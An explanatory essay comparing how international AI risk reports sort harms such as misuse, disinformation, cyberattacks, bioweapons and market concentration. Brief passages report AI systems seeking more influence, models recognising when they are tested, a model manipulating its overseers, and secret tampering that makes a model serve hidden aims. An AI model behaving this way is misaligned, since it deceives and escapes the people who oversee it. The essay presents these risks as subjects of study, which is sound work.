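# How International Reports Classify the Risks of Advanced AI: Misuse, Information Integrity and Market Concentration

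## What these reports are and how they sort risks

Since 2023, governments, intergovernmental organisations and regulators have published assessments of the harm that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) does now or might do later. Panels of independent scientists wrote some of them, ministries and agencies wrote others, and one is a statute. They cover many of the same harms, such as fraud, cyberattacks, biological weapons, false information, surveillance, lost jobs and the power of a few very large companies. But they group these harms under different headings, and a harm with its own heading in one report may have none in another.

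A risk classification is a set of headings with a rule for deciding which risks go under each. Ideally it covers every risk and puts each under only one heading, but few classifications do both. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 74 frameworks containing 1,725 risks. Many of the frameworks aimed to be complete but allowed the same risk under several headings, while others were short and left risks out. Frameworks can also use the same word differently. In one, "privacy" refers to the risk that a model leaks personal data from its training material, and in another it means freedom from government surveillance, so a reader who compares two reports by matching their headings can end up comparing different harms.

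### Why a heading matters

When a report has a chapter on cyberattacks, someone has to review the evidence on them, evaluators have a reason to build a test, and a ministry has a term it can write into a rule. Harms without a heading tend not to be reviewed, tested for or regulated, largely because no one is responsible for them.

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) scored 684 U.S. federal documents on AI for their coverage of 24 types of risk. The documents date from January 2020 to January 2026 and include bills that never became law. A document earned the top mark for a risk only if it described governance measures with clear procedures. The security of AI systems came up in 332 documents, 73 of which earned the top mark. Environmental harm came up in 38, with two at the top mark, and the centralisation of power came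 up in 21, with one. Hung and colleagues suggest that risks such as insecure systems and leaks of private data are covered better because regulators already had categories for them before AI.

Their figures bear out about half of that. Familiar categories do get mentioned far more often. But of the documents that mention system security only 22 per cent reach the top mark, against 45 per cent for the much smaller group that mention toxic content, so an established category seems to buy a mention more reliably than it buys detail. The data also leave out general laws. Antitrust law restrains powerful companies without a word about AI, and it would not show up in the count. Nor is a missing category the only possible reason for silence, since legislators may avoid the distribution of wealth and power because they cannot agree about it. The study supports a tendency, then, and says little about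 what causes it. (The 24 types are a classification too. A harm outside them would have scored nothing, because nobody was looking for it.)

### The basic terms

Most of the reports concern general-purpose AI, meaning models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, or that developers can adapt to do them. A model is the trained program, and a system is the model plus the parts that make it usable, such as a chat window. General-purpose AI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so a model stops being frontier AI once newer models surpass it.

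The reports also differ on how narrow a system can be and still count as "general-purpose". The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (October 2023) excludes the image generator DALL·E 3 and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as too narrow. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists DALL·E 3 and a later version of AlphaFold among its examples of general-purpose AI.

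Misuse, or malicious use, is harm that someone causes on purpose with an AI system. A malfunction is harm from a system that fails or behaves in ways its developer or user did not intend. Loss of control is an extreme malfunction in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Misuse and malfunction can overlap. For example, a person might deliberately give an AI system a goal that leads it to escape human control. The UK government paper classifies this case as loss of control, although it also fits the definition of misuse.

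Information integrity means that people can find accurate information and tell it from false or manipulated content. Misinformation (false information) and disinformation (false information spread in order to deceive) both damage it. The text of a false article doesn't show which of the two it is, so a scheme that separates them depends on knowing the intention of whoever passed it on.

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. In general-purpose AI, it starts with the cost of training a leading model, which can reach hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Few firms can pay that much before earning anything. Power concentration is control over AI, and the political influence it brings, in the hands of a few firms or states. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of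 Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns that general-purpose AI could centralise decisions in a few companies to a degree never seen before.

Power concentration and market concentration can occur without each other. A government that built a model solely for its own police would add to power concentration without selling anything, and a firm might dominate the market for email-drafting software with little or no political influence. Dependence is a separate risk. A single point of failure is a model, supplier or service on which so many depend that a fault in it harms them all at once. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on the resilience of British financial firms, describes how this happens. Each firm reasonably chooses a good supplier but cannot see how exposed the others are, and many choose the same one. A flaw in one model then reaches all of them together.

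### Four sorting principles

A sorting principle is the question a report uses to divide risks, and four of these principles recur across the reports. Suppose a saver loses her money after following false investment advice from a chatbot.

Bengio and colleagues sort risks mainly by how the harm arises. If a person loses money by following a chatbot's bad advice, the loss counts as misuse when a swindler set the chatbot up to give that advice, and as a malfunction when the chatbot produced it in error. A third group, systemic risks, covers harm to society that follows from the wide deployment of general-purpose AI.

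If risks are sorted by who suffers the harm, the saver's loss counts as harm to individuals, whoever caused it, and forged news reports that spoil an election count as harm to society.

Sorting risks by the area of life they harm puts the loss under finance, along with a market crash set off by a trading program.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" in the legal sense if its capabilities pass a set level. Its provider then has extra duties, even if the model has not caused anyone to lose money.

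Sorting risks by cause helps identify a remedy, because guarding against swindlers and fixing an unreliable model are different jobs. It works badly when no one event or person is the cause. Slattery and colleagues, who coded risks by the entity that causes them, by intention and by timing, put 21 per cent in an "Other" category because the source was ambiguous or lay in the interaction between people and machines. Sorting by victim works better for slow, cumulative harm but doesn't suggest a remedy. Sorting by field suits governments, which already have a finance ministry and a health ministry, but the report then has to describe the same AI fault in every chapter. A legal threshold gives a regulator something to check, but leaves whatever falls below it to other rules or to none.

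Few schemes sort risks by a single criterion. Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks by field, into seven domains, but these domains still partly depend on intention. False information that a model generates inadvertently falls under misinformation, while disinformation campaigns fall under malicious actors, along with surveillance.

### The British discussion paper of October 2023

The present wave of reports began with the British discussion paper, which did not commit the government to anything. The government published it on 26 October 2023, a week before an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, to inform the discussions there, according to its press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023). Outside experts commented on the paper, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the *International AI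 Safety Report*. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023) contributed an annex on future risks with the help of more than 50 experts.

Officials sorted the risks into three groups. Societal harms covered a degraded information environment, disruption of the labour market, and bias. Misuse covered help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and disinformation. Loss of control covered people gradually handing over important decisions until they could not take them back, and AI systems acting to increase their own influence. Officials noted that this last risk was contested, with many experts thinking it very unlikely and many others thinking it could be permanent and catastrophic.

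The heading "societal harms" groups risks by who suffers, while "misuse" and "loss of control" group them by how the harm arises, so a single harm can fit under two headings. False information is a societal harm when a model spreads it by accident and misuse when a propagandist spreads it, although the reader may be equally misled either way. Officials also remarked that discrimination by a model can count as a failure to behave as its developers intended, which would make bias a malfunction, but they left it among the societal harms.

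Market concentration got no heading of its own. It appears among the "cross cutting risk factors", conditions that make other risks worse, along with missing safety standards and weak incentives for developers to spend money on safety. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, officials covered current capabilities, projected capabilities and possible impact. For market concentration they wrote two paragraphs, on the high cost of entry, how early leads grow, and what customers lose when they have little choice. Those paragraphs briefly mention surveillance as one result of that loss of choice, which is an odd place for it, since police can use AI to watch people however competitive the market that supplied the software.

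### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) sorts risks into two tiers. Representatives of 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to it at the summit. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) dates the agreement to 1 November 2023, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The first tier covers "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, including intentional misuse and unintended problems of control. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI that amplifies disinformation. The second tier is broader and less urgent in tone. It lists matters the signatories agreed governments need to address, including human rights, fairness, transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. They also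 noted the risk of manipulated and deceptive content.

Neither tier includes surveillance, market concentration, power concentration, military use, job losses or environmental damage, though many later documents cover the last two. Employment appears only as an area where organisations already use AI, and climate only as something AI might help with. A week earlier, British officials had given the labour market its own section and mentioned market power. The signatories did not explain their omissions. Perhaps a text that both the United States and China had to accept was unlikely to dwell on governments' own uses of AI, but that would explain the omission of surveillance and military use better than the omission of jobs.

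Bengio and colleagues trace their mandate to the summit and cite the declaration's concern with the frontier as their reason for focusing on risks that arise there. In the declaration, the signatories also accepted that countries might make their own "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

### The documents that followed

The United Nations has two bodies of independent experts of its own, separate from Bengio's team: an advisory body that the Secretary-General appointed in 2023, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, asked an expert group for its priority risks. National officials in Washington, Beijing and New Delhi also took up the work of classifying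 AI risks. In Washington this was done at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Competition authorities and human rights bodies start from older law, and each tends to focus on one kind of harm. Of the documents in the table, only the EU's AI Act itself creates new legal duties.

| Body and document | Date | Author | Mandate | Binding? | Main sorting principle |
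|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report* | January 2025; second edition February 2026 | Independent scientists | 2023 AI Safety Summit | No | How the harm arises |
| OECD expert group on AI futures | November 2024 | Experts, with OECD staff | OECD's own work on AI | No | Experts' judgement of priority |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, *Governing AI for Humanity* | September 2024 | Independent experts | UN Secretary-General | No | Who suffers the harm |
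| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 2026 | Independent scientists | UN General Assembly | No | Field of life |
| European Union, AI Act | 2024 | Legislators | EU treaties | Yes | Legal threshold |
| NIST, *Generative AI Profile* | July 2024 | Officials | Presidential order of October 2023, since revoked | No | Mixed list |
| China, *AI Safety Governance Framework* | September 2024; version 2.0 September 2025 | Standards committee under official direction | China's Global AI Governance Initiative | No | How the harm arises |
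| India, *AI Governance Guidelines* | November 2025 | Committee for the IT ministry | IT ministry | No | Mainly how the harm arises |
| EU, UK and US competition authorities, joint statement on generative AI | July 2024 | Regulators | Competition law | Statement no, underlying law yes | One field: markets |
| UN human rights office and related bodies | 2021 onwards | Officials and independent experts | UN Human Rights Council | Reports no, underlying treaties yes | Who suffers the harm, and which right |

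## The International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The countries at the Bletchley Park summit, together with the EU and the UN, agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio has chaired the report since then, and his team published an interim version in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. All three versions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but the topics under those headings have changed considerably.

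### How the team works

Each participating country or organisation nominates a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the writers, but governments have no say in what the report contains. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), lists 75 contributing experts and a panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The OECD joined for the first full *International AI Safety Report*, to which 96 experts contributed. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), reports more than 100 experts and a panel from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. China has had a member on all three panels. The United States had a Commerce Department official on the 2024 and 2025 panels but does not appear on the 2026 list.

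Panel members give only technical feedback. In 2026 the drafts went to outside specialists on each subject, then to the panel, senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which build models that the report assesses. The writers accepted the comments they thought were right and made the final decisions, so no company or government could remove a finding. A government with a seat on the panel therefore doesn't necessarily agree with the text.

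The International AI Safety Report is a different kind of document from the Bletchley Declaration, in which signatories had to accept every line. The declaration did not mention job losses or market concentration, but the interim report had a section on each six months later.

The report makes no policy recommendations. Most risk sections in the 2026 edition end instead with the difficulties policymakers face, such as the danger that broad limits on hacking tools would also hamper the people who defend computer systems. Bengio and colleagues add that including a risk in the report does not imply that it is likely, severe or in need of a policy response.

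### The evidence dilemma

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that fast progress in AI creates for governments. If they act before the evidence is firm, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait, a sudden jump in AI capabilities may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent.

The team met this problem while finishing that edition, which it stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Before publication the next month, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that beat every earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests, including one that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio,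 Clare and Prunkl) later explained why the team had begun to publish shorter "Key Updates" between editions. One of these updates, published in November 2025, covered technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*).

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why the evidence comes so slowly. There are gaps in the science, and researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output or predict what it will do next. Developers also keep much of what they know private, competition rewards early release, and public bodies adapt slowly. Only the scientific gaps look likely to shrink with time, and only if someone funds the research. A government that waits without demanding information from developers may be no better informed a year later.

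The general statement of the dilemma also hides differences between harms. A ministry can repeal a clumsy rule on labelling AI images, but nobody can recall an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) once it is released. The case for acting early is stronger where a mistake cannot be undone, even if the evidence is equally thin in both cases.

The 2025 edition describes two kinds of scheme that make the choice easier without removing it. In one, new evidence of a risk triggers specific safeguards that the developer has already prepared. In the other, the developer must show evidence of safety before release. Both depend on tests that catch dangerous abilities in time. The 2026 edition reports that models more often recognise when they are being tested, and that tests before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards.

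### Three editions, three lists

The table gives the section headings of each edition, with matching topics in the same row.

| Group | Interim report, May 2024 | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
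| | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| | Dual use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias | No section |
| | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market | Labour market | Labour market impacts |
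| | Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide | No section |
| | Market concentration and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | No section |
| | Environment | Environment | No section |
| | Privacy | Privacy | No section |
| | Copyright infringement | Copyright infringement | No section |
| | No section | No section | Risks to human autonomy |
| Outside the three groups | Cross-cutting risk factors, technical and societal | Impact of open-weight models | Open-weight models, now in the chapter on risk management |

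The list of risks changed little between the interim report and the first full edition. The full edition renamed "dual use science", meaning research that can serve both good and harmful ends, to the more direct "biological and chemical attacks". It also removed the cross-cutting factors, such as pressure on developers to release products quickly, from the risk chapter. A new section on technical and societal challenges, in the chapter on managing risk, seems to serve the same purpose.

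The large change came in 2026, when the report cut the thirteen topics within the three groups to eight. It dropped six sections: bias, the research divide between countries, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, and copyright. It added a section on human autonomy, which deals with how reliance on AI affects people's thinking and choices.

After consulting widely, Bengio and colleagues deliberately limited this edition to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They reasoned that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other assessments, notably that of the UN's scientific panel, which published its own report in July 2026. In a footnote they give bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of topics that the 2025 edition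 covered and this one does not. They do not mention market concentration or the research divide there, although this edition also dropped those sections.

The rule explains some of these cuts better than others. Copyright disputes arise with old and new models alike, so a report on the frontier can reasonably leave them out. Market concentration is harder to exclude on that ground, since it stems from the cost of frontier models. The rule also doesn't fully explain what stayed. The 2025 report listed scams, sexual images made without consent, unreliable output, biased output and privacy violations together as well-established harms. The 2026 report kept sections on the first three but dropped those on bias and privacy. The wish not to duplicate the UN panel's work probably explains more of the selection than the focus on the frontier does.

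The team's last full conclusions on the six topics therefore date from January 2025. That month's *International AI Safety Report* warned that reliance on a few systems could create single points of failure in finance and healthcare. It traced much of the research divide to unequal access to computing power, and found no clear sign that the growth in AI's use of energy, water and raw materials was slowing. It reported privacy leaks but no evidence of widespread violations, and described subtler forms of bias uncovered by new research. It also noted that companies facing legal uncertainty over copyright disclose less about their training data, which makes safety research by outsiders harder.

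The 2026 edition covers parts of the missing topics under other headings. The chapter on capabilities discusses AI's demand for electricity and whether a shortage of power will slow progress, which the team thinks probably won't happen before 2030. The edition treats the gap between countries as a gap in adoption, with more than half of working-age people using AI in Singapore and under 10 per cent in many poorer economies. In a foreword, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists "concentration of power" among the challenges the edition reviews. No section has that title, but a box in the section on cyberattacks covers tampering, in which someone interferes with a model during its development so that it secretly serves their aims. Some researchers fear that a small group could gain hidden influence over very capable models this way, while others expect ordinary security measures to prevent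 it.

### AI-generated content and crime

Of the four kinds of malicious use, harm from AI-generated content has the most documented cases, but Bengio and colleagues cannot estimate its extent. Scammers have cloned the voices of executives and family members and persuaded victims to transfer money, sometimes millions. Others use fabricated images to blackmail people or ruin their reputations. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 per cent said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Women and girls are the main targets, and schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps on classmates.

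The fakes have also become harder to spot. After a five-minute conversation, participants in one study mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human's 77 per cent of the time. In another study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80 per cent of cases. Warning labels on AI-generated videos helped only a little, raising the share that viewers correctly identified from 10.7 to 21.6 per cent. Detection cannot remedy some of the harm, since sexual images of a child do damage even when everyone knows they are AI-generated.

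Most of the evidence on how often these harms occur comes from databases of reported incidents, including one run by the OECD. The number of reports has risen steeply since 2021. Part of the increase may reflect more attention from journalists, while shame keeps many victims and firms from reporting, so the count could be too high or too low. The International AI Safety Report concludes that the harm is real and serious, but that nobody has the data to say how common it is.

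### Influence and manipulation

The heading for this topic named both disinformation and public opinion in 2024, but neither by 2026. The International AI Safety Report now concentrates on manipulation, which it describes as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, as opposed to persuading them with honest arguments. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two.

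Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs in experiments at least as well as non-expert humans can, and that real-world manipulation with AI occurs but is not yet widespread. Their real-world evidence is thinner than their laboratory evidence. AI companies that investigated covert influence operations using their models found little sign that people shared the output widely, and only about 1 per cent of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading is classified as AI-generated. The team adds that success in an experiment might not carry over outside the laboratory, where distributing a message often costs more than writing it, and where people have more to lose by changing their minds and hear competing views.

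The companies' findings deserve some caution because the companies were investigating misuse of their own products. The 1 per cent figure depends on people recognising content as AI-generated, which the report's section on fake content shows they often fail to do. Still, both findings support the same conclusion, and the argument about distribution costs doesn't depend on detection. "Not yet widespread" seems a fair reading of the evidence up to late 2025.

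The International AI Safety Report describes the future of AI manipulation as uncertain. Manipulation could grow as models improve, as people become attached to chatbots, or as developers train models on whether users were convinced. It could also level off. Researchers do not know whether AI is equally good at instilling true and false beliefs. Labelling content as AI-generated has not reduced its persuasive effect, and filtering out manipulative answers would require a workable definition of manipulation.

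### Cyberattacks

The judgement on cyberattacks became firmer across the three editions, more so than almost any other. In the 2024 interim report, Bengio and colleagues found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. By 2026 they had strong evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations. Attackers use it to study known software weaknesses, write malicious code and help that code avoid detection. Underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to people who could not have built them.

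The most prominent number in this part of the report is 77 per cent, the share of vulnerabilities that one AI system found in a competition. The summary describes these as vulnerabilities in real software. The fuller account later in the edition shows that the organisers had planted them in real programs, although the system also found some unplanned flaws. The result is impressive, but it does not measure how often AI finds the flaws that programmers leave by accident. Performance was also uneven across contests, and a system that ranked in the top 3 per cent in one at high-school level solved nothing in a professional one.

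Human labour limits how many attacks a group can mount, so it matters how much of an attack AI can carry out alone. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. The International AI Safety Report found that, as of the end of 2025, there was no known case of AI conducting a real attack from start to finish, and that systems lost track of long operations or failed to recover from simple errors. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found in 2026 that these models were quickly getting better at doing cyber tasks on their own, so those limits are a poor guide to later models.

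The International AI Safety Report is cautious about whether AI has made cyberattacks more frequent or more damaging. Security firms reported a 32 per cent rise in attacks on people's login identities in the first half of 2025, and larger rises in ransomware, which locks or steals a victim's data for payment. The report judges that AI very likely contributed to the growth in deceptive messages and deepfakes, because AI can readily produce them and several sources report their use. It judges AI's role in data theft and ransomware to be limited and probably secondary. Better detection could also account for some of the reported rise.

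The International AI Safety Report does not say whether attackers or defenders gain more. A tool that finds a flaw helps whoever runs it first. But defenders, unlike attackers, need tools to meet a reliability standard before using them in a hospital or power grid. Attackers can also run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no company can block their account.

### Biological and chemical weapons

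The 2024 interim report found no strong evidence that general-purpose AI helped people develop biological weapons more than the internet already did. The following year's report stated that one company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". In 2025 several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models might help a beginner make such a weapon. Bengio and colleagues treat this as one of the main developments since the first edition.

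It is also an example of the evidence dilemma, since each company chose to act without having established whether its model was dangerous in this way.

The main reason for concern is that models do well on tests of knowledge. In one study, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of the experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. AI can also find and combine public information and explain it to someone without training. But that person would still have to obtain controlled materials and equipment and carry out delicate procedures by hand, and experts disagree about how hard these steps are.

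An uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI, would give a direct answer. Such studies are hard to run because research on actual weapons could break national security law or the treaties that ban them, and the most relevant data is often classified, so researchers use harmless substitute tasks. Earlier studies found little or no effect, usually too small to distinguish from chance. A 2025 study by Anthropic found that AI helped substantially on tasks standing in for acquiring a weapon, and the team called for larger studies to confirm results like it.

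Specialised biological design tools pose a related risk. One survey found that 23 per cent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that more than three-fifths of those were fully open source. Another found that only 3 per cent of 375 tools had any safeguards. However, such tools often produce designs that fail in the laboratory, and many of them help researchers find drugs, so restricting them would also hinder that work.

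### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

The largest uplift study came out in the same month as the 2026 edition, too late for the writers to use. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, help beginners do practical laboratory work. Their study appears to be the trial that Bengio's team mentioned as still awaiting results, since the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund both.

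Researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone, without teaching or instructions, on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a benign virus as a stand-in. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

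The preregistered measure of success was completing the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). The LLM group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers broke four tasks into a total of 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the LLM group than in the other group reached the step.

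The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without LLMs and 40 per cent with them. There were so few successes that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned at the outset. This analysis suggests that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the results are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

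The real danger could be smaller than the trial suggests, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, both of which a real attacker would have to find, and because the DNA task was easier than its real counterpart. It could also be greater, because participants had only four hours of training in using LLMs, two-fifths of the LLM group never uploaded an image, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. They tested only beginners, so the trial did not measure what AI adds for someone who already has the skills.

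The trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a seat on its advisory board, and the researchers consulted them on the design. AI companies have an interest in a reassuring result. But the funders had no authority over the design, and advance registration and blind judging make it harder for that interest to bias the result.

The trial mainly adds to the 2026 edition a measure of the gap between test scores and working results. The models available to the beginners included o3, which had outscored 94 per cent of virologists on a written test. Yet the models often gave them DNA sequences that were wrong, which beginners had no way to recognise, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Bengio and colleagues had already warned of such a gap in general terms. The trial supports their caution about inferring risk from test scores, at least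 for beginners using the models of mid-2025. It also shows why evidence lags, since the results appeared six months after the last session, when the companies already had newer models on the market.

### Malfunctions and systemic risks

Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI has become more reliable since 2025 but still invents facts, writes faulty code and gives bad medical advice. They worry most about AI agents, systems that act on their own, because people have less chance to catch an error before it does harm. Agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way. This is about the closest the edition comes to the old section on single points of failure.

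The International AI Safety Report judges that the AI systems of late 2025 lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, though they were improving at relevant ones, such as working without supervision. Experts' estimates of how likely loss of control is in the coming years range from implausible to likely. The report lists no confirmed case and bases its concern on how systems behaved in tests, some of which used artificial settings.

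The findings on jobs are mixed. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment. Other studies found fewer young workers in the most exposed occupations, while the numbers of older workers held steady or grew. These results don't contradict each other, because overall employment can stay level while employment in one age group falls. The evidence on human autonomy is newer and more scattered. In one study, doctors' ability to find tumours unaided had fallen by about 6 per cent after several months of working with AI.

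### A campaign that fits every group

A group that floods social media with AI-generated recordings of a politician is causing harm deliberately. This is malicious use, and the International AI Safety Report covers influence operations under that heading. If enough such recordings circulate, people may also stop trusting genuine ones. That loss of trust is a systemic risk because it results from wide use of the technology rather than from any single campaign.

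The International AI Safety Report describes its risk categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, says that a risk may cut across several of them, and handles the overlaps mostly through cross-references. Its section on influence notes in one sentence that manipulative content could erode trust in information at a systemic level. The section refers readers to the one on loss of control, because a model might manipulate the people who oversee it, and to the one on autonomy. It also covers harm that nobody intended, which is not malicious use by the report's own definitions. One example is emotional dependence on a chatbot that its developers tuned to keep users engaged.

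Cross-references are usually sensible because they avoid repeating the same studies under three headings. But they only work if the other section covers the topic, and neither section discusses public trust at any length. The section on autonomy covers the quality of the information that individuals receive and leaves manipulation to the section on influence, which examines whether AI-generated content changes people's beliefs and how widely it spreads.

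These questions are useful for assessing a campaign but not for assessing trust, because a campaign can fail to convince anyone and still give people a reason to doubt the next real recording. In its section on crime, the International AI Safety Report notes that deepfakes may undermine the reliability of evidence in court. A judge could doubt a genuine video without ever having been deceived by a fake one. The finding that manipulation is "not yet widespread" therefore does not show how much trust the public has already lost.

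## Two expert surveys: the OECD's ten priority risks and the UN advisory body's list

Bengio's team reads the research on each harm and reports how strong the evidence is. In 2024 two other bodies instead asked experts which harms governments should worry about. The OECD drew on its own expert group for a list of ten priority risks. An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General sorted risks by who or what is vulnerable to them, and UN staff polled 348 experts on its behalf about 14 kinds of harm. Cyberattacks head the OECD's list but were not among the 14 options in the UN poll.

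### From 38 risks to ten

The OECD announced its Expert Group on AI Futures in July 2023 to consider how AI might develop, since its other groups already dealt with current AI. The members came from fields including robotics, defence and philosophy, and about a third were women, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, led the group with Francesca Rossi, who heads AI ethics at IBM, and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. By June 2024 it had more than 65 members.

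In its first year, the group collected 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options through research, discussion and a survey of its members, according to the OECD's (2024) summary of the June 2024 meeting. The group then worked with OECD staff on a report about the ten most important of each. The summary contains no rule for narrowing the 38 risks to ten. The finished report, the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), came out on 14 November 2024.

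The survey respondents had also discussed what should be on the list, and they disagreed. At the June meeting, several members wanted a separate stream of work on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines at least as intelligent as humans across a broad range of tasks. Others thought the subject already got too much attention, and one suspected that large technology companies talked it up to raise money. Another member wanted the group to concentrate on the risks with the best evidence. A single ranked list hides such disagreements, because a risk that half the group puts at the top and the other half puts at the bottom ends up in the middle, beside one that everybody finds mildly worrying.

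### The ten in order

The order and explanations below come from the OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a web post introducing the report.

| | Risk | What the OECD puts under it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sophisticated cyber threats | Attacks that take less skill than before, such as convincing phishing messages, and attacks on systems like energy grids |
| 2 | Manipulation and disinformation | Deepfakes and synthetic text, especially in politics, and the loss of trust that follows |
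| 3 | Competitive race dynamics | Companies and countries putting speed before safety |
| 4 | Misaligned objectives | AI systems whose aims do not match human intentions, with effects from biased hiring to possible catastrophe |
| 5 | Excessive power concentration | Control of AI research and computing power by a few companies in a few countries |
| 6 | AI incidents and disasters in critical systems | Wrong diagnoses, traffic accidents, financial collapse, failures of water or electricity |
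| 7 | Invasive surveillance and privacy invasions | Tracking people by facial recognition, censoring them online in real time |
| 8 | Government incapacity to keep up with technological change | Outdated rules and unclear liability |
| 9 | Opacity and accountability issues | Decisions that nobody can explain |
| 10 | Exacerbation of inequality | Richer countries and people gaining most from AI |

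Misuse risks take the first two places on the OECD's list, but the second category is broad. The report's abstract describes it as "manipulation, disinformation, fraud and resulting harms to democracy", so an expert worried about scam calls and one worried about elections could both have voted for it.

The OECD ranks concentrated power fifth. A few companies control the computing power that advanced models need, and some experts argue that whoever controls the key systems could turn that market position into political power, and then into widespread surveillance and authoritarian rule. (The OECD examined competition in AI markets in a separate paper.) Surveillance, which the OECD ranks seventh as a separate risk, is therefore also partly a consequence of the fifth. One combined heading might have ranked higher than either, but the web post includes no scores, so readers can't check this or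 tell whether the two risks were close.

The ten risks also mix harms, such as cyberattacks and surveillance, with causes of harm, such as racing between developers, slow governments and opaque systems. The OECD itself describes opacity as a cross-cutting risk that can make many of the others worse. British officials had kept conditions of this kind separate from harms in their discussion paper the year before. Ranking the two together makes the order hard to interpret, because slow government (eighth) is placed below failures in critical systems (sixth) but may be one cause of them. Still, including causes is useful, because a ministry that slowed the race would probably reduce several of the other risks at once, and a ranking of harms alone would not show that.

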